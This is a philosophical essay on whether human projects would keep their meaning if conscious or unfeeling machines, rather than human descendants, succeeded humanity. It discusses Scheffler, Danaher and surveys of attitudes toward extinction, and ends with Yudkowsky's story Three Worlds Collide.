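Two of the philosophers who commented on the lectures, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, thought he had overstated how much we would lose. Frankfurt argued that many things would still matter because we value them for themselves. People could still enjoy music and friendship, and a doctor who relieved somebody's pain would still have done something worthwhile. Wolf questioned whether despair would be reasonable. Humanity will die out some day anyway, and we don't usually think this makes our lives pointless, so it isn't obvious why an earlier end should. She suggested the last people could still find good reason to look after each other. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also argued that value and meaning might survive in both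 scenarios.

These objections seem right about having lunch with a friend, but they don't apply to planting a forest. As long as some of what we do depends on someone being around later, we can ask whether machines would fill that role.

### Machines in place of the missing generations

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher extended Scheffler's argument from human beings to machines. He noted that we would despair in the infertile world even if we had never expected to have children, so he thought that we don't need a genetic tie to later generations. We need them to live roughly as we do, with similar ways of thinking, values and projects, and to be willing to build on our knowledge, art and traditions. Robots could do all this, and might do it more reliably because they would be less prone to disease. Danaher concluded that we have a reason to create them now, since the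 prospect would make our lives more meaningful.

The infertile world in the novel shows that we want somebody to come after us, even if they aren't our own family. But this argument can't show whether they have to be human, because in the novel nobody comes at all. A person who needs human successors and a person who would be content with human-like ones would both despair there. To tell them apart, we have to imagine a world in which machines succeed us instead of people.

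Danaher also briefly answers the worry that the machines might feel nothing. He says we can only infer that other people are conscious, so robots that behave as we do should worry us no more than future humans do. But future humans will also have brains like ours, whereas a machine might behave like us only because it learned from records of our behavior.

Danaher doesn't compare different kinds of machine, so the comparison below extends both his argument and Scheffler's. Suppose people in the infertile world know whether the strangers, the unfeeling machines or the heirs will take over after the last human dies of old age. None of these successors will kill anyone. Four people wonder whether to carry on with what they are doing.

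A cancer researcher gets the least from any of these successors, because machines don't get cancer. A cure would help people for as long as there are people. After that, the successors might still use it to treat dogs.

A mathematician with a half-proved theorem does better. Even the unfeeling machines might finish the proof and use it, which should satisfy her if she only wanted the theorem proved. If she wanted somebody to understand it, she needs the strangers or the heirs. But very clever machines might prove the theorem in an afternoon without her notes, in which case mathematics would go on and her part in it would make no difference. This is a real loss, but it comes from being outdone, so she would suffer it just as much if the machines lived alongside her grandchildren.

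A grandmother has taught her family a song that her own grandmother sang on New Year's Eve. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people keep up to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime, so the grandmother needs a successor who will value the song too. One of the heirs could do this if she taught it the song. The strangers would have no reason to sing it. The unfeeling machines could play a recording every New Year's Eve, but they would not be continuing the tradition, because they could not value the song.

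The novelist needs readers who can be moved by a story. The heirs might be excellent readers. The strangers might study his book closely and never understand why the heroine didn't open the letter, and he would have to decide whether that was better than having no readers.

So the choice between the supernova and the unfeeling machines might matter to the mathematician, even though the grandmother had no reason to care about it. With the heirs, three of the four have something to work for. Someone could still object that these three are deceiving themselves, and that machines can't really read a novel or keep up a song, but that wouldn't apply to heirs who were conscious and had grown up among us.

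False hope wouldn't be enough. Danaher cites Scheffler's point that if we considered taking a pill that would make us wrongly believe in later generations, it would not seem to preserve the value of what we do. If a company promised the last people conscious heirs but switched on the unfeeling machines after they died, it would have cheated the novelist, even though he would never find out.

Mark Johnston, another critic of Scheffler, complained that the conjecture turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation gets its meaning from the next until there is no next generation. Danaher takes this as a reason to want sturdier successors, but they would only postpone the collapse. It seems better to deny, as Danaher also does, that a collapse in the far future would ruin everything before it. If a cure for cancer helped people for ten thousand years, it would have been worth finding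 even if everyone then died.

Some projects, such as science, belong to humanity as a whole. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, examines Jonathan Knutzen's argument that further cultural developments would make our history more meaningful, so it would be bad for us to die out before they happened. According to Masny, Knutzen's reason for avoiding extinction would not apply if humanity had never taken up science or had already completed it. If Knutzen is right, we might hope that our successors would complete science for us. Masny objects that if meaning in a history works as it does in a life, our reasons to avoid extinction are quite different from the ones Knutzen gives. The comparison with a life also makes the hope look doubtful. If a student dies and somebody else finishes her thesis, we may be glad for the subject, but we wouldn't usually say that this made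 her life more complete. It might be different if she had trained the person who finished it.

### Being remembered

The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought that extinction would make everyone who had ever lived die a "second death". Once nobody remained to remember them, it would be as if they had never existed. Extinction wouldn't literally erase the past, since Cleopatra would still have ruled Egypt even if everyone forgot her, but nobody would be left to admire or misunderstand her.

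Machines could keep our records and so prevent a second death, in which people are forgotten after they die. A paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, would instead use the records as raw material. If the machines felt nothing, the records would have no conscious reader, but keeping them would still be better than destroying them, because a conscious being might find them later.

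Scheffler's account of why we want others to remember us implies that a stored record of us would not be enough. He thinks it comforts us to know that people who care about us will outlive us, because the future then seems "like a party one had to leave early". The heirs could give this comfort to people who had known them, but machines that killed us could not, even if they remembered every one of us by name.

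It may still be some consolation to be remembered by one's killers. Most of what we know about Vercingetorix, who led the Gauls against Rome, comes from Julius Caesar, who defeated him and later had him executed. Vercingetorix might have preferred this to being forgotten, but it is hard to believe he found it comforting in prison. Killers also have a motive to portray their victims unfavorably, though their records can outlast that motive. Many modern readers of Caesar sympathize with the Gauls, and Vercingetorix now has a large statue in Burgundy. If the strangers kept our books, some later machine might read them and be sorry. That would be a small consolation, but we wouldn't have it if a supernova killed us.

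### What people say about extinction

Scheffler and his critics were guessing how people would feel. The psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested part of this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking people how bad extinction would be. They used a version of Parfit's comparison with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Respondents ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers took the second answer to mean that a respondent found extinction "uniquely bad".

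The researchers gave different groups different versions. The table shows the percentage of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who had ranked the outcomes as expected. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students.

| What the respondents read | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with nothing added | 23% | 19% | 37% |
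| The same, but about zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors go on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the victims and forget the long term. The results differed among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad.

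The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertile world, and in both countries most respondents did not find total sterility uniquely bad. In the United States, the share who did was not significantly higher than for the plain version. This doesn't refute Scheffler, because respondents were comparing outcomes and weren't asked whether they would still go to work. They might also have thought that 80 per cent of people being unable to have children was already terrible.

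The low figures don't show that most people hold an equivalence view, because someone can believe that the absence of later generations is a further loss but a smaller one than the deaths of over six billion people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Their participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they tended to think extinction bad whether or not anyone suffered. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said extinction within a hundred years would be bad, and about 7 per cent in each said it would be good. In a Chinese sample of 143, the figures were 70 and 9 per cent. The rest thought it neither good nor bad.

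The most popular reasons people gave for thinking extinction would be bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that it would be painful for those who died. The successors would preserve much of the progress, and nobody dies violently in this scenario. Whether they would fulfill the duty depends on whether future generations have to be human, which the stated reason doesn't specify.

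Neither team asked about successors. Schubert and colleagues told respondents in the version with the very good future that extinction would mean the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture". A follow-up study could instead tell another group that conscious machines would keep the knowledge and culture and live well. If fewer people in that group found extinction uniquely bad, that would suggest that people partly fear losing culture or happy lives, and that machines could make up for that loss.

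It is hard to find any survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks people what they think of machines replacing us. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. These answers could come equally from people who would hate to see machines replace us and from people who wouldn't mind.

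### A choice between alteration and an exploding star

Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) presents a harder case, because the successors in it would be ourselves and our children. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The first eats most of its own conscious young and considers this the highest virtue. The second has abolished its own suffering, is much more powerful than the other two species, and can't bear to leave either of them as they are. It proposes a compromise in which all three species change. Human beings would no longer feel pain or embarrassment, and would eat some of their own infants before the infants became conscious. The powerful aliens would also adopt some of the others' values.

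Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the aliens alter humanity. In the other, which he called the true ending, the humans blow up the star of an inhabited system, killing billions of people and cutting the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

The altered people would meet nearly every standard we might set for a successor. They would be conscious and happy, have human parents, and remember us. Cancer would no longer hurt anyone, and mathematics would go on. The novelist would have the most to fear, because people who had never suffered might read *Anna Karenina* and not understand why earlier readers valued it. He could reasonably see this as a serious loss, but it is much less clear that he could see it as a reason to kill billions of people, many of whom might have preferred to live with the change.

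The people who blow up the star allow the rest of humanity to go on unaltered. The story would support the supernova claim only if the alternative to being altered were the death of every human being, and that were no worse. But then no unaltered people would be left to protect. A mother might grieve if an operation would leave her son cheerful, affectionate and unable to understand a sad song, but she wouldn't ask the surgeon to let him die instead.
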